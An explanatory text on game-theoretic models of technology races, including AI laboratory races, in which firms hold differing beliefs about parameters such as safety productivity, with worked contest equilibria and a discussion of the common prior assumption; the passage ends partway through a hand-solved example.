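# Nash equilibria in technology races between firms that hold different beliefs about the model's parameters

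## Setting up the race and stating what each firm believes

In a technology race, several firms spend money to develop the same thing, and the first to succeed takes most or all of the reward. Drug companies race for patents, for example, and AI laboratories race to build the most capable system. Economists study these races with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. A model of a race needs firms, a prize, a cost of trying, and a rule for how the firms' efforts determine their chances of winning. The modeller uses these to work out how hard each firm will try and, where the technology is dangerous, how likely the race is to end badly.

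The parameters of such a model are fixed numbers that no firm gets to choose, such as the value of the prize or the cost of making the product safe. Modellers usually assume that every firm knows them, but real firms often don't, and they don't all make the same mistake. A laboratory that thinks safety is cheap and a rival that thinks it is expensive may choose quite different budgets even if they are otherwise identical, and at least one of them is wrong. The modeller therefore has to specify the parameter's true value and, separately, the value each firm believes it has.

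### A race in which nobody disagrees

Two firms compete for a prize worth 1, and each unit of effort costs 1. Firm 1 puts in effort x and firm 2 puts in effort y. Firm 1's chance of winning is its share of the total, x/(x + y), so a firm that supplies three quarters of the effort wins three times in four. Economists call a rule of this kind a contest success function. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, compare it to a production function, except that the output is a probability and the rivals' inputs count against you. Firm 1's expected payoff is its chance of the prize minus what it spends:

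x/(x + y) − x

Each extra unit of effort raises firm 1's chance of winning by less than the last. The gain per extra unit is y/(x + y)², and firm 1 should add effort until that gain falls to the unit's cost, which is 1. Solving for x gives √y − y, which Corchón derives for this case in *The theory of contests*. This is firm 1's best response, the effort that maximises its expected payoff given what firm 2 does. The best response is 0.16 if firm 2 spends 0.04, 0.24 if it spends 0.36, and 0.25 if it spends 0.25.

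That last pair is the predicted outcome because it is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one per firm, in which each is a best response to the others, so no firm gains by changing its choice alone. Here each firm spends 0.25, wins half the time, and expects a net payoff of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. If firm 2 stays at 0.25 and firm 1 raises its spending to 0.35, firm 1 wins 58% of the time but expects only 0.23. If firm 1 instead cuts its spending to 0.15, it expects 0.225.

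Both firms would be better off if both spent less. If each spent 0.1, each would still win half the time and expect a payoff of 0.4. But the best response to 0.1 is about 0.22, which would raise the deviating firm's expected payoff to about 0.47, so the restraint does not last unless something enforces it. More competitors increase the waste. By Corchón's formula, each of n firms spends (n − 1)/n². With four firms, that is 0.19 each and 0.75 in total, and the total approaches the full value of the prize as the number of firms grows.

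The share rule is a convenient choice, but not the only one. Each effort can be raised to a power μ before taking shares. A higher μ makes the contest more decisive, and in the limit the biggest spender is certain to win. Other models make the chance of winning depend on the gap between rivals instead of the ratio. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) has a frontrunner's chance follow a logistic curve in its capability lead, so that a lead equal to the model's uncertainty parameter wins 73% of the time. The share rule also implies that removing a third contestant leaves the relative chances of the other two unchanged, which can fail. Corchón gives the example of a three-team league in which teams 1 and 2 each take the title half the time, yet team 1 would always win if team 3 stayed home.

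### Where race models come from

The contest above leaves out time, but the first economic models of racing included it. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) has each firm pay a lump sum up front, after which it finishes at a random date. A larger sum makes an early date more likely, and the first firm to finish takes the whole prize. A firm's chance of having won by a given date is its share of total research intensity multiplied by the chance that at least one firm has finished by then. That share is a contest success function.

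Loury concluded that each firm invests less as the number of rivals grows. Lee and Wilde (1980), in their reformulation of *Market Structure and Innovation*, changed one assumption, letting firms pay as they go until one succeeds, and found that each firm instead spends more as rivals are added. The result can therefore depend on a seemingly minor detail of the set-up. Reinganum's 1982 model allows spending to vary over time, so that firms can respond to each other during the race. Her later survey, *The Timing of Innovation* (1989), compares the three models.

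All three models are "memoryless" (Doraszelski 2003) because what a firm learned from past research has no bearing on its chance of success today. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* objects that this is hardly a race, since no firm can ever pull ahead. But memorylessness simplifies the analysis, because a race with no history to track reduces to a single choice of effort. Baye and Hoppe (2003), in *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games*, formally linked patent-race models to rent-seeking models.

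Assuming that the winner takes all can change whether competing firms do more or less research than colluding firms would. In a numerical example in *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (Doraszelski, 2008), the winner receives 0.23 and the loser nothing, and each firm's research effort is 0.167, about twice the 0.085 that two colluding firms would choose. When the loser can copy the invention immediately and for free, effort falls to 0.073, well below the colluding level of 0.129 for that case. Models of dangerous races mostly keep the loser's reward at zero.

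*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) introduced the risk of disaster into race models. Teams race to build the first powerful AI in this model. Each team has a capability c and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Safety therefore slows a team down. A team may also dislike seeing a rival succeed. Armstrong and colleagues call the strength of this dislike enmity, and they found that more teams and more enmity generally make disaster more likely.

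The literature has grown quickly since then, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) traces its lineage from Loury's generation through Armstrong and colleagues to the present. Some of the newest models include time again. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose a development speed at every date, anywhere from a full pause to full speed. For disagreement between firms, though, the best place to start is an older model with a single round of choices, because it includes the disagreement explicitly.

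### The model of Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models firms that each buy computing power ("compute") at a price r per unit and use an amount Xp for performance and Xs for safety. All firms choose at the same time.

Performance p depends on the compute that goes into it:

p = B·Xp^β

B is the firm's productivity at performance research, and β sets how fast returns diminish. With β = 0.5, doubling performance takes four times the compute. Jensen and colleagues chose this form because, in experiments on neural networks, performance tends to scale with compute in roughly this way.

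Safety s has a similar equation with one more piece:

s = A·Xs^α·p^(−θ)

A is safety productivity, or how much safety a unit of spending buys, and α does for safety what β does for performance. The last factor links performance and safety. When θ is above zero, a more capable system is harder to make safe, so every advance in performance reduces the safety a firm already has. When θ is zero, performance does not affect safety. θ can also be negative if only safe products perform well in the market. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both safe and capable. There is much less evidence for the safety equation than for the performance equation, and it comes from a few AI safety benchmarks, so firms could reasonably disagree about A.

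The number s is the odds of a safe outcome, so the probability of a safe outcome is s/(1 + s). For example, odds of 2 to 1 mean a two-thirds chance that the firm causes no disaster.

A firm's chance of winning, q, is its performance, p, divided by the sum of all firms' performances. This is the same rule as in the simple contest, with performance in place of effort. A does not appear in this rule, so two firms that disagree only about A will agree, for any given set of budgets, about each firm's chance of winning.

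Jensen and colleagues then offer two assumptions about where a disaster can come from.

- **Independent risks.** Every firm can cause one, whether or not it wins. The probability that none does, which they call aggregate safety and write σ, is the product of all the firms' s/(1 + s).
- **Winner-only risk.** Only the winner's technology is dangerous. Aggregate safety is then an average of the firms' s/(1 + s), weighted by their chances of winning.

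Armstrong and colleagues use winner-only risk, meaning that only the winning firm can cause a disaster. This assumption fits a danger that begins when a firm deploys the finished system. If the technology is hazardous to develop or test, independent risks for each firm fit better.

The payoff puts the pieces together. Write σᵢ for the probability of a safe outcome if firm i wins. Under winner-only risk that is firm i's own s/(1 + s), and under independent risks it is simply σ. Then firm i expects

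uᵢ = σᵢ·qᵢ − (1 − σ)·dᵢ − r·(Xs + Xp)

The first term is the chance of winning safely times a prize of 1. The second is the chance of a disaster times dᵢ, the harm it does to firm i, whoever causes it. The third is the cost of compute. Because the prize is 1, the other quantities are in units of the prize, and dᵢ = 1 means that a disaster hurts firm i as much as a safe win helps it.

For example, let α = β = 0.5, θ = 1, B = 1, A = 10, d = 1 and r = 0.2, and suppose each of two firms puts 0.25 units of compute into performance and 0.01 into safety. These budgets keep the arithmetic simple but are not an equilibrium. Performance is 0.5 for both firms, so each wins half the time. Safety is 10 × 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, which gives each firm a two-thirds chance of causing no disaster. Aggregate safety is 2/3 × 2/3, or 44%, under independent risks and 67% under winner-only risk. In the winner-only case,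 each firm's expected payoff is 0.333 − 0.333 − 0.052 = −0.052.

Both firms expect a net loss from racing, but under winner-only risk neither would do better by stopping. A firm that cut its spending to almost nothing would let its rival win, still face a one-in-three chance of disaster, and have an expected payoff of about −0.33, which is a larger loss than it expects from racing.

As in the simple contest, Jensen and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, but each firm now makes two choices. No simple formula gives the equilibrium, so they compute it numerically.

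### Letting the firms disagree

Up to this point, every firm has held the same, correct beliefs about the parameters. To let beliefs differ, Jensen and colleagues have each firm maximise the same payoff formula as above, but with its own believed values for the parameters. Each firm knows exactly what the others believe and still keeps its own beliefs, which economists call agreeing to disagree.

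In the main example, two firms have the same A, whose true value is 10. Firm 1 believes it is 10, and firm 2 believes it is higher, say 40. With the budgets worked through earlier, firm 1 computes a safety of 2 for each firm and a 67% chance of a safe outcome, while firm 2 computes a safety of 8 and an 89% chance. Under winner-only risk, firm 2 therefore expects a payoff of 0.444 − 0.111 − 0.052 = 0.28 from the same spending that firm 1 expects to lose from. But firm 2 knows that firm 1 believes A is 10, and it uses that value to predict firm 1's spending, even if it thinks that spending is misguided.

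Jensen and colleagues call a firm "safety-conscious" if it believes A is low, meaning that it takes more investment to reduce risk. The label can mislead because a firm with this belief may invest more in safety to reach a target, or give up and invest less, depending on the rest of the model.

The model must also specify whether the parameter A describes the technology, and so is the same for every firm, or describes one firm's own methods. With winner-only risk and d = 0, this choice doesn't affect a firm's decisions, because its payoff doesn't depend on the rival's safety. With independent risks it matters a great deal, because a rival's disaster would destroy the winner's prize. A firm that is optimistic about the technology then worries less about every firm's safety, while a firm that is optimistic only about its own engineers still worries about its rivals'.

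### Beliefs, preferences and information

Three things can make otherwise identical firms behave differently, and it is easy to take one for another.

Firms hold different beliefs when they give different answers to a question of fact, so at most one of them is right. In *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2024), for instance, an overconfident player overestimates how much his own effort affects the outcome. But the term "optimism" does not always refer to a difference in beliefs. Suppose firm 1 has a head start in the simple contest, so that its effort counts with weight 0.6 and firm 2's with weight 0.4. Corchón describes a firm with a larger weight as more optimistic, but the two firms agree on the weights and everything else. Each spends 0.24, and firm 1 expects a payoff of 0.36 while firm 2 expects 0.16. Now suppose instead that the firms disagree, each thinking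 the head start is its own. Each still spends 0.24, but both now expect a payoff of 0.36, and their believed chances of winning add up to 120%.

Firms with different preferences want different things, and neither need be mistaken. Enmity in the model of Armstrong and colleagues is a preference. The disaster cost d is harder to classify. In an appendix, Jensen and colleagues let d differ between firms and describe the high-d firm as one that "believes" disasters to be more costly. That wording is right if d is the money a firm would lose, since the firm could be wrong about the amount. But if d measures how much the firm's owners mind a catastrophe, it is a preference rather than a belief that could be wrong. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain-language summary of the model, Jensen cautions that the case for helping "safety-conscious" firms depends on what exactly that phrase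 means.

The equations look the same whether firms value the prize differently or hold different beliefs about its value, so behaviour alone does not reveal which is the case. Suppose firm 1 in the simple contest acts as though the prize were worth 2, while firm 2 acts as though it were worth 1. By Corchón's formulas, firm 1 spends 0.44, firm 2 spends 0.22, and firm 1 wins two times in three. If firm 1 really does value the prize at 2, its choice is sound and its expected payoff is 0.89. If the prize is worth only 1 to firm 1 and it has misjudged, it still expects 0.89, but its true expected payoff is 0.22. Spending may also fail to distinguish a difference in valuation from a difference in cost. Corchón points out that dividing a firm's whole payoff by its valuation changes none of its choices, so a firm that values the prize at 2 acts exactly like one that values it at 1 and pays half as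 much for effort.

Different information means that one firm has seen something another has not. In one version of *Racing to the Precipice*, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. The teams do not disagree, because they all accept that capabilities come from the same uniform distribution, and a team that learned a rival's capability would adopt that number. Economists call this shared starting point a common prior. Private information of this sort can increase the risk of disaster. With two teams, full enmity and capabilities between 0 and 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues put the chance of disaster at one half when teams know nobody's capability, even their own, and at two thirds when each knows only its own. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager compare unknown, private and public capabilities, and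 find that revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects on risk.

One way to tell the cases apart is to consider what would happen if the firms shared all their information. Differences due to private information would disappear, but differences in preferences would remain. The kind of disagreement that Jensen and colleagues model would also remain, because their firms already know each other's views and keep their own.

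### What the modeller has to write down

For a race with disagreement about A, the example above needs these entries:

| Input | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| True value of A | 10 |
| Firm 1's believed value | 10 |
| Firm 2's believed value | 40 |
| What each firm knows of the other's belief | Both numbers; each also knows that the other knows them |

Each firm bases its spending on its belief about A, so a modeller can predict the spending without knowing A's true value. The true value is needed to work out how likely a disaster is or how well a firm has actually done.

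A firm may be unsure of a parameter's value, and replacing its uncertainty with an average can distort the model. Suppose a firm thinks A is equally likely to be 10 or 40. With the budgets of the worked case, its chance of causing no disaster is 67% if A is 10 and 89% if A is 40, which averages 78%. Using the average A of 25 instead gives 83%, which overstates the firm's confidence that it will cause no disaster.

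Modellers leave the last row of the table blank more often than any other, even though the prediction depends on it. If firm 1 wrongly assumes that firm 2 also believes the value is 10, firm 1's spending will be a best response to a budget that firm 2 does not choose.

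## Choosing an equilibrium concept: what firms know of each other's beliefs

To choose a budget, a firm has to predict what its rival will spend, and that depends on what the rival believes. Different assumptions about what each firm knows of the other's beliefs can therefore lead to different equilibria, even if each firm's own beliefs about the parameters do not change.

A small contest shows how much the answers can differ between equilibrium concepts. As before, effort costs 1 per unit and a firm's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. The true prize is 1, as firm 1 believes, but firm 2 believes it is 2.

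Write V₁ and V₂ for the believed prizes and x₁ and x₂ for the efforts. By its own beliefs, firm 1 expects

V₁·x₁/(x₁ + x₂) − x₁

As in the contest without disagreement, firm 1 should add effort until the gain from an extra unit, now V₁·x₂/(x₁ + x₂)², falls to 1. Its best response is therefore

x₁ = √(V₁·x₂) − x₂

Firm 2's best response has the same form, √(V₂·x₁) − x₁. If firm 2 spends 0.5, firm 1 should spend √0.5 − 0.5, or about 0.207. But firm 1 needs to know x₂ to use the formula, and it can't work out x₂ from its own belief about the prize.

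### Both firms know that they disagree

Under known disagreement, each firm knows what the other believes about the parameters and thinks the other is mistaken. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris make this assumption for contests between overconfident players. In their model, a player recognises that a biased opponent's perceptions are wrong, trusts its own, and correctly understands what everyone else believes.

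Each firm now has both numbers and can work out the whole equilibrium. In equilibrium both firms' gains from an extra unit of effort equal 1, so V₁·x₂ = V₂·x₁, and the firms' efforts stand in the same proportion as their believed prizes. Putting x₂ = x₁·V₂/V₁ into firm 1's best response gives

x₁ = V₁²·V₂/(V₁ + V₂)²

and firm 2's effort is the same expression with the labels swapped. So firm 1 spends 2/9 and firm 2 spends 4/9. To check, firm 1's best response to 4/9 is √(4/9) − 4/9 = 2/9, and firm 2's best response to 2/9 is √(2 × 2/9) − 2/9 = 4/9.

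These efforts are the same as in the earlier example of a firm that misjudges the prize, with the labels swapped, and firm 2's true payoff is again 2/9. Firm 1 wins with probability 1/3, so its true payoff is 1/3 − 2/9 = 1/9. Firm 2, which has the wrong belief, earns more than firm 1 here, but less than the 1/4 it would have earned by believing the truth.

The equations don't distinguish a mistaken belief about the prize from a real difference in its value, so the modeller is solving an ordinary contest. Lien, Zhao and Zheng (2020), in *Perception Bias in Tullock Contests*, report the same efforts for two unbiased players who really value the prize at 1 and 2. (A Tullock contest uses the share rule or a generalisation of it.) Any method for solving games with known payoffs therefore also works when firms know each other's beliefs.

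The welfare interpretation does not carry over so easily. The firms' believed payoffs, 8/9 for firm 2 and 1/9 for firm 1, add up to 1. This total would be their combined gain from the contest if firm 2 really valued the prize at 2, and it would then be good that firm 2 wins more often. But if the prize is worth 1 to whichever firm gets it, the firms spend 2/3 in total to win it, so their combined gain is 1/3 whoever wins.

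Ranking outcomes by believed payoffs can even put them in the wrong order. *Disagreement, Information, and Welfare* (Čopič) studies a stylised situation in which two people form assessments that fit the evidence they see. Disagreement gives the lowest total welfare, but both people may hold assessments under which they expect to be better off than if they agreed.

### Where known disagreement comes from

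Economists developed this approach partly to deal with people who misjudge themselves. Squintani (2006), in *Mistaken self-perception and equilibrium*, gives the example of an entrepreneur who presents a very bold plan to a venture capitalist to signal great ability. The venture capitalist knows that many entrepreneurs are overconfident and discounts the plan. An equilibrium requires the entrepreneur to anticipate this response, but the response makes no sense to her because she doesn't know that she is overconfident.

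Squintani defines two kinds of equilibrium. In a "naive" equilibrium, each player chooses a best response and correctly anticipates the other's strategy, but need not be able to explain it. In a "sophisticated" equilibrium, the players must also be able to make sense of each other's strategies, given how they themselves understand the game. Squintani proves that a naive equilibrium always exists and is equivalent to an equilibrium between players who agree to disagree. A sophisticated equilibrium may not exist, and there is none in a simplified version of the entrepreneur's problem. One does exist if the investor faces a large population of applicants and everyone knows how many of them are overconfident. The entrepreneur can then explain the investor's strategy by supposing that the investor can't tell she is one of the good applicants.

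In the prize contest, firm 2 only has to predict that firm 1 will spend 2/9. It can do this because it knows what firm 1 believes, or because it has watched firm 1's spending for long enough. A firm might forecast its rival's budget very well without knowing the reasoning behind it.

*The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) covers a much wider range of games. Each player's perceived payoff is the true payoff plus a term for the player's disposition, such as optimism. Players choose actions to maximise the perceived payoff but receive the true one. Jensen and colleagues' model of an AI race has the same structure, with the believed value of A (safety productivity) in place of the disposition.

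Known disagreement best fits firms that state their views openly and have heard each other's arguments. There is some evidence that people see others' mistakes more readily than their own. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris cite a survey in which experienced financial managers thought other managers were likely to be overconfident but did not recognise it in themselves, and a field experiment with a similar result among people in internet businesses. But they also cite a laboratory experiment by Ludwig and Nafziger in which most participants believed that other people were unbiased. Someone who believes that both he and his rival are unbiased has little reason to expect that they will disagree.

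### Each firm assumes that its rival agrees

Suppose neither firm knows the other's belief about the prize, and each assumes the other shares its own. Firm 1 thinks both firms believe the prize is 1, so it spends a quarter of that, 0.25. Firm 2 thinks both believe the prize is 2, so it spends 0.5. Firm 1 expected to win half the time but wins only a third. The true payoffs are 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12 for firm 1 and 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 for firm 2, both lower than under known disagreement.

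This pair of efforts is not a Nash equilibrium under either the true payoffs or the believed ones. Each firm plays its part in the equilibrium of a game that only it believes is being played. If the modeller calls the result an equilibrium, readers will assume that the firms predict each other's efforts correctly, which they don't.

It may also be that only one firm knows of the disagreement. If firm 1 knows what firm 2 believes, and knows that firm 2 still assumes agreement, it can predict that firm 2 will spend 0.5 and will respond by spending 0.207. If firm 1 instead thought that firm 2 knew of the disagreement, it would expect firm 2 to spend 4/9 and would spend 2/9 itself. If only firm 2 knows, firm 1 spends 0.25 and firm 2 responds with √(2 × 0.25) − 0.25, or about 0.457.

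In an intermediate case, each firm supposes that its rival's belief lies halfway between the firm's own belief and the one the rival really holds. If each then solves the contest as though its guess were common knowledge, firm 1 spends 0.24 and firm 2 about 0.49. The modeller can vary how far each firm projects its own view onto the other to see whether the conclusion depends on it.

Firm 2's optimism does it less harm when firm 1 knows about it. When neither firm knows of the disagreement, firm 2's true payoff is 0.167. If firm 1 learns of it, firm 1 reduces its effort, and firm 2's true payoff rises to 0.207. Thomas Schelling wrote about this kind of advantage in 1960. Heifetz and colleagues argue that a small bias does its owner almost no direct harm, because it moves the owner only slightly away from the best choice, but it can change what rivals do by much more. The companion paper *What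 to maximize if you must* (2007) concludes that some degree of bias therefore benefits its owner in almost every game. Our contest is one of the exceptions, because when two equal firms are at the equilibrium, a small change in one firm's effort leaves the other's best response unchanged. Squintani finds that overconfidence cannot make players better off when they can only infer each other's state of mind from how they play.

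Assumed agreement fits secretive firms, or a new field in which no firm has yet had reason to ask what the others believe. It is hard to sustain once firms can see each other's spending. Suppose the contest repeats, and each firm responds to what its rival spent last time. Efforts that start at 0.25 and 0.5 move to 0.207 and 0.457, then 0.219 and 0.436, then 0.224 and 0.443, and settle at 2/9 and 4/9. Heifetz and colleagues show that efforts converge in this way under a general condition, roughly that each firm's best response changes by less than its rival's effort does. They suggest that this convergence may justify using the Nash equilibrium even where players cannot at first see each other's biases.

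### A common prior and private information

Now suppose that each firm commissions a private estimate of the prize. Both firms know that each estimate is equally likely to be 1 or 2, independently of the other, and that the prize's expected value given both estimates is their mean. The firms therefore have a common prior. Firm 1's estimate is 1, and firm 2's is 2.

Firm 1 expects the prize to be worth 1.25, not 1. Firm 2's estimate is equally likely to be 1 or 2, so the prize is equally likely to be worth 1 or 1.5. By the same reasoning, firm 2 expects it to be worth 1.75.

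The concept for this situation is Bayesian equilibrium. Instead of a single effort for each firm, the modeller looks for a plan, which gives an effort for every estimate the firm might have received, and each plan must be a best response to the other. Let a be the effort of a firm with a low estimate and b the effort of a firm with a high one. A firm with a low estimate faces a rival who spends a when the prize is 1, and b when it is 1.5, with equal chance. Setting the average gain from an extra unit of effort equal to its cost, and doing the same for a firm with a high estimate, gives

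a = 1/8 + ¾·ab/(a + b)²

b = 1/4 + ¾·ab/(a + b)²

so b is exactly 1/8 more than a. The solution is about 0.307 for a and 0.432 for b. Firm 1 spends much more than the 0.222 it spent under known disagreement, because it now takes seriously the possibility that firm 2 has seen something encouraging.

If the firms showed each other their estimates, both would value the prize at 1.5 and each would spend 1.5/4 = 0.375. If the prize turned out to be 1, both would have overestimated it, and each would have a true payoff of 0.125. Their combined spending of 0.75 is higher than the 0.667 they spend when they knowingly disagree, so firms that pool their views don't necessarily do better as a group.

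| What the firms know | Firm 1's effort | Firm 2's effort | Firm 1's true payoff | Firm 2's true payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both know that they disagree | 0.222 | 0.444 | 0.111 | 0.222 |
| Only firm 1 knows | 0.207 | 0.500 | 0.086 | 0.207 |
| Only firm 2 knows | 0.250 | 0.457 | 0.104 | 0.189 |
| Each assumes agreement | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| Common prior, private estimates | 0.307 | 0.432 | 0.108 | 0.152 |
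| Common prior, shared estimates | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

A common prior suits firms that would read the same evidence in the same way but keep their test results secret. Real cases can combine private information with different priors. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris describe a model by Deng and colleagues in which a new employee privately knows his own cost of effort, while an established colleague starts with a biased estimate of the probability that this cost is low. The modeller can still compute a Bayesian equilibrium by giving each player a separate prior.

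### Can rational firms knowingly disagree?

Many economists would object to a model in which rational firms know that they disagree. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, observes that the vast majority of work on differences in information assumes a common prior, explicitly or implicitly.

John Harsanyi, who worked out in the 1960s how to analyse games with private information, gave the main argument for the common prior assumption. As Hédoin (2016) explains in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, Harsanyi thought that two people's probabilities could differ only because they had different information or because one of them was not fully rational. He also had a practical motive, since a common prior lets a modeller represent everything the players don't know about each other as an opening move by chance, with odds that all the players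 accept.

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if people share a prior and their current probabilities are common knowledge (everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on), then those probabilities must be equal. In the example with private estimates, firm 1 would value the prize at 1.25 and firm 2 at 1.75. Once they announced these figures, each could infer the other's estimate, and both would move to 1.5. On this view, if two firms still believe 1 and 2 after hearing each other's opinions, at least one is not treating the other's opinion as evidence.

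The theorem assumes a common prior, however, so it can't be a reason to accept one. Hédoin makes a similar complaint about a defence that Aumann published in 1998. Aumann derived a common prior by assuming that people with the same information have the same probabilities and that they update by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Hédoin replies that the first assumption already states the conclusion informally. Bayes' rule determines how a firm should revise its starting belief, but not what that belief should be. Morris asks why economists let people have their own utilities but not their own probabilities, when the standard theory of choice derives both separately for each person.

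Defenders of the common prior worry that without it "anything goes", because a modeller could explain any behaviour by choosing suitable beliefs. This is true in the prize contest, where any pair of positive efforts is an equilibrium under known disagreement for some pair of believed prizes. Efforts of 0.1 and 0.9, for example, follow from believed prizes of about 1.11 and 10. Hédoin, drawing on Morris, answers that economists have the same freedom with preferences and use it all the time. That is fair, but a modeller who assumes known disagreement still needs evidence of what the firms believe that doesn't come from the spending the model is meant to explain.

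Financial markets are the usual evidence against the common prior. If traders shared one, buyers would infer something about an asset from a seller's willingness to sell, and differences in information alone would not lead them to trade. Yet people trade in enormous volumes. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* lists other possible reasons for this, including attitudes to risk, limited rationality and the cost of exchanging information, so heavy trading does not prove that priors differ. Aumann wrote that there was no evidence, or even an argument, that commonly known differences in priors were tenable. Hédoin finds this surprising and offers sports betting as a counterexample.

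It is also unclear what the prior describes. Faruk Gul, in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, considers two readings. The prior could be a belief that players held at some earlier time, but then nothing guarantees that they all held the same one. Or it could be only a convenient way to write down what the players believe now, including their beliefs about each other, in which case an assumption about the prior has no clear meaning. According to Hédoin, Aumann replied that the earlier stage could be hypothetical. For a race, the modeller would have to imagine a time before any firm had done any research, when they all agreed about the prize.

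Nyarko (2010) shows that among all the combinations of beliefs that players could hold about each other, those consistent with a common prior have measure zero, so beliefs picked at random would almost never fit one. But firms don't acquire beliefs at random, and people who trained in the same places and read the same papers may hold similar beliefs. Hédoin takes up Herbert Gintis's similar suggestion that common priors are a product of a common culture.

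A common prior is probably easier to justify for some parameters than for others. Hédoin allows that rational people's estimates may converge for natural events that repeat often, though only under fairly special conditions. Hédoin is much more doubtful about social events, whose probabilities depend on what people believe. A drug company estimating how often a familiar type of compound passes its trials can consult a long record that its rivals have also seen. No such record exists for the value of a technology that nobody has built, or for the cost of making it safe, so careful firms could start with very different views of both.

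### Beliefs that must fit what the firms observe

So far, the modeller has assigned each firm a belief. If firms race repeatedly, or receive results along the way, some beliefs will conflict with what the firms observe. Economists have equilibrium concepts that describe the point at which learning stops, and these limit which disagreements can last.

In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is optimal given the player's beliefs, and nothing the player observes contradicts those beliefs. The beliefs may still be wrong about situations that never arise. A firm that is certain its rival would exploit any pause will never pause, so it will never find out whether it is right. Esponda and Pouzo (2026) point out in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* that such a player can have a correct model of the game and only lack evidence about the parts that play never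 reaches.

Suppose the two firms compete for a similar prize every year. If they can observe efforts and winners but not what the prize turns out to be worth, the efforts 2/9 and 4/9 are self-confirming. Firm 2 expects its rival to spend 2/9 and expects to win two times in three, and both expectations are correct. The efforts under assumed agreement are not self-confirming, because firm 1 expects its rival to spend 0.25 and sees it spend 0.5. If the firms can also see what the prize is worth, they find that firm 2's belief is wrong too, and the only self-confirming equilibrium is the one in which both believe the prize is worth 1 and spend 0.25.

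Some beliefs survive even when the evidence contradicts them. *Berk–Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) models players who consider only certain possibilities, possibly all false. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is optimal given the player's belief, and that belief fits the data best among those the player considers possible. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the fit by how poorly a proposed set of probabilities predicts data generated by the true ones. Nash and self-confirming equilibrium are special cases in which the players' models are correctly specified.

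In a coin-flipping example from the 2026 work, an observer watches flips of a fair coin but allows only for a 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9 chance of heads. With enough flips, the observer becomes certain of 0.6, the closest of the four to the true chance. An observer who allows only for 0.25 and 0.75, which fit equally well, keeps swinging between near-certainty of one and of the other.

The prize contest can work the same way. Suppose the prize is a product that earns 4 if it sells and nothing if it fails, and that it sells a quarter of the time, so it is worth 1 on average. Firm 1 considers a one-quarter chance possible and learns that it is correct. Firm 2 is sure that the chance is either one half or three quarters. It sees the product sell in only a quarter of the races, settles on one half as the better fit, and values the prize at 2. The efforts are again 2/9 for firm 1 and 4/9 for firm 2,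 but now firm 2's mistake persists because it has ruled out the true chance.

This happens only if firm 2 is stubborn enough never to ask whether both of its numbers might be wrong. Esponda and Pouzo acknowledge that the work they review rules out such doubts by assumption. They find this natural when players don't recognise their bias, but less so when people know that their model is an approximation. In Bonomi's *The Disagreement Dividend* (2024), players instead know that they disagree, and switch to the other player's view when the results are too surprising under their own.

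Sometimes even plentiful evidence can't settle a dispute. In *Rational Disagreement* (Al-Najjar and Uhlig, 2026), everyone correctly anticipates the overall distribution of outcomes, but people disagree about which individuals perform better than others. Similarly, ten firms might all know that one of them will win each race, while each thinks itself the most likely winner. The overall record would be consistent with each firm's belief, and one of them might be right.

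All of these concepts suit industries that run many races, such as the drug industry. But in a race to be first with something unprecedented, firms spend their budgets before anyone wins. The winner may learn what the prize was worth, but too late to change its effort. During the race, firms can at most observe each other's spending. That evidence is consistent with known disagreement, under which each firm spends exactly what its rival expects.

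## Computing the equilibrium

When each firm knows what its rival believes, a modeller can compute the equilibrium in five steps.

1. Write each firm's expected payoff with that firm's own believed values.
2. Pick starting budgets for all the firms.
3. Find each firm's best response to its rivals' current budgets, and replace the old budgets with these.
4. Repeat step 3 until the budgets stop changing.
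5. Check that no firm could gain by any other choice, including spending nothing.

Jensen and colleagues use this method to solve their general model. Their solver starts from a proposed performance budget and safety budget for each firm. In each round, it replaces each firm's budgets with the pair that maximises that firm's payoff, given its rivals' budgets from the previous round. It stops when the changes fall below a small threshold. Jensen and colleagues warn that convergence is not guaranteed, but report that the process works well in practice.

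Step 5 is needed because the software may not find a firm's true best response. It often searches for a maximum by moving uphill from the current budget, and it can stop at a budget that is better only than those close to it.

### An example to solve by hand

Two firms race under winner-only risk, with α = β = 1, θ = 0, B = 1, d = 0, a true A of 10 and a compute price r of 0.2. These values are simpler than those in the earlier worked case. Performance now equals the compute a firm spends on it, the odds of a safe outcome are A·Xs, and a disaster costs a firm nothing beyond the prize. By its own beliefs, firm i expects

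uᵢ = qᵢ·sᵢ/(1 + sᵢ) − r·(Xsᵢ + Xpᵢ), with sᵢ = Aᵢ·Xsᵢ

where Aᵢ is the value of A that firm i believes.

Take safety first. One more unit of safety compute raises s by Aᵢ, which raises the probability of a safe outcome by Aᵢ/(1 + sᵢ)². The firm benefits only if it wins, so its gain is qᵢ·Aᵢ/(1 + sᵢ)². It should keep adding compute until this gain falls to the price r, which gives 1 + sᵢ = √(Aᵢqᵢ/r). The probability of a safe outcome is 1 − 1/(1 + sᵢ), so

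believed safety of firm i: σᵢ = 1 − √(r/(Aᵢqᵢ))

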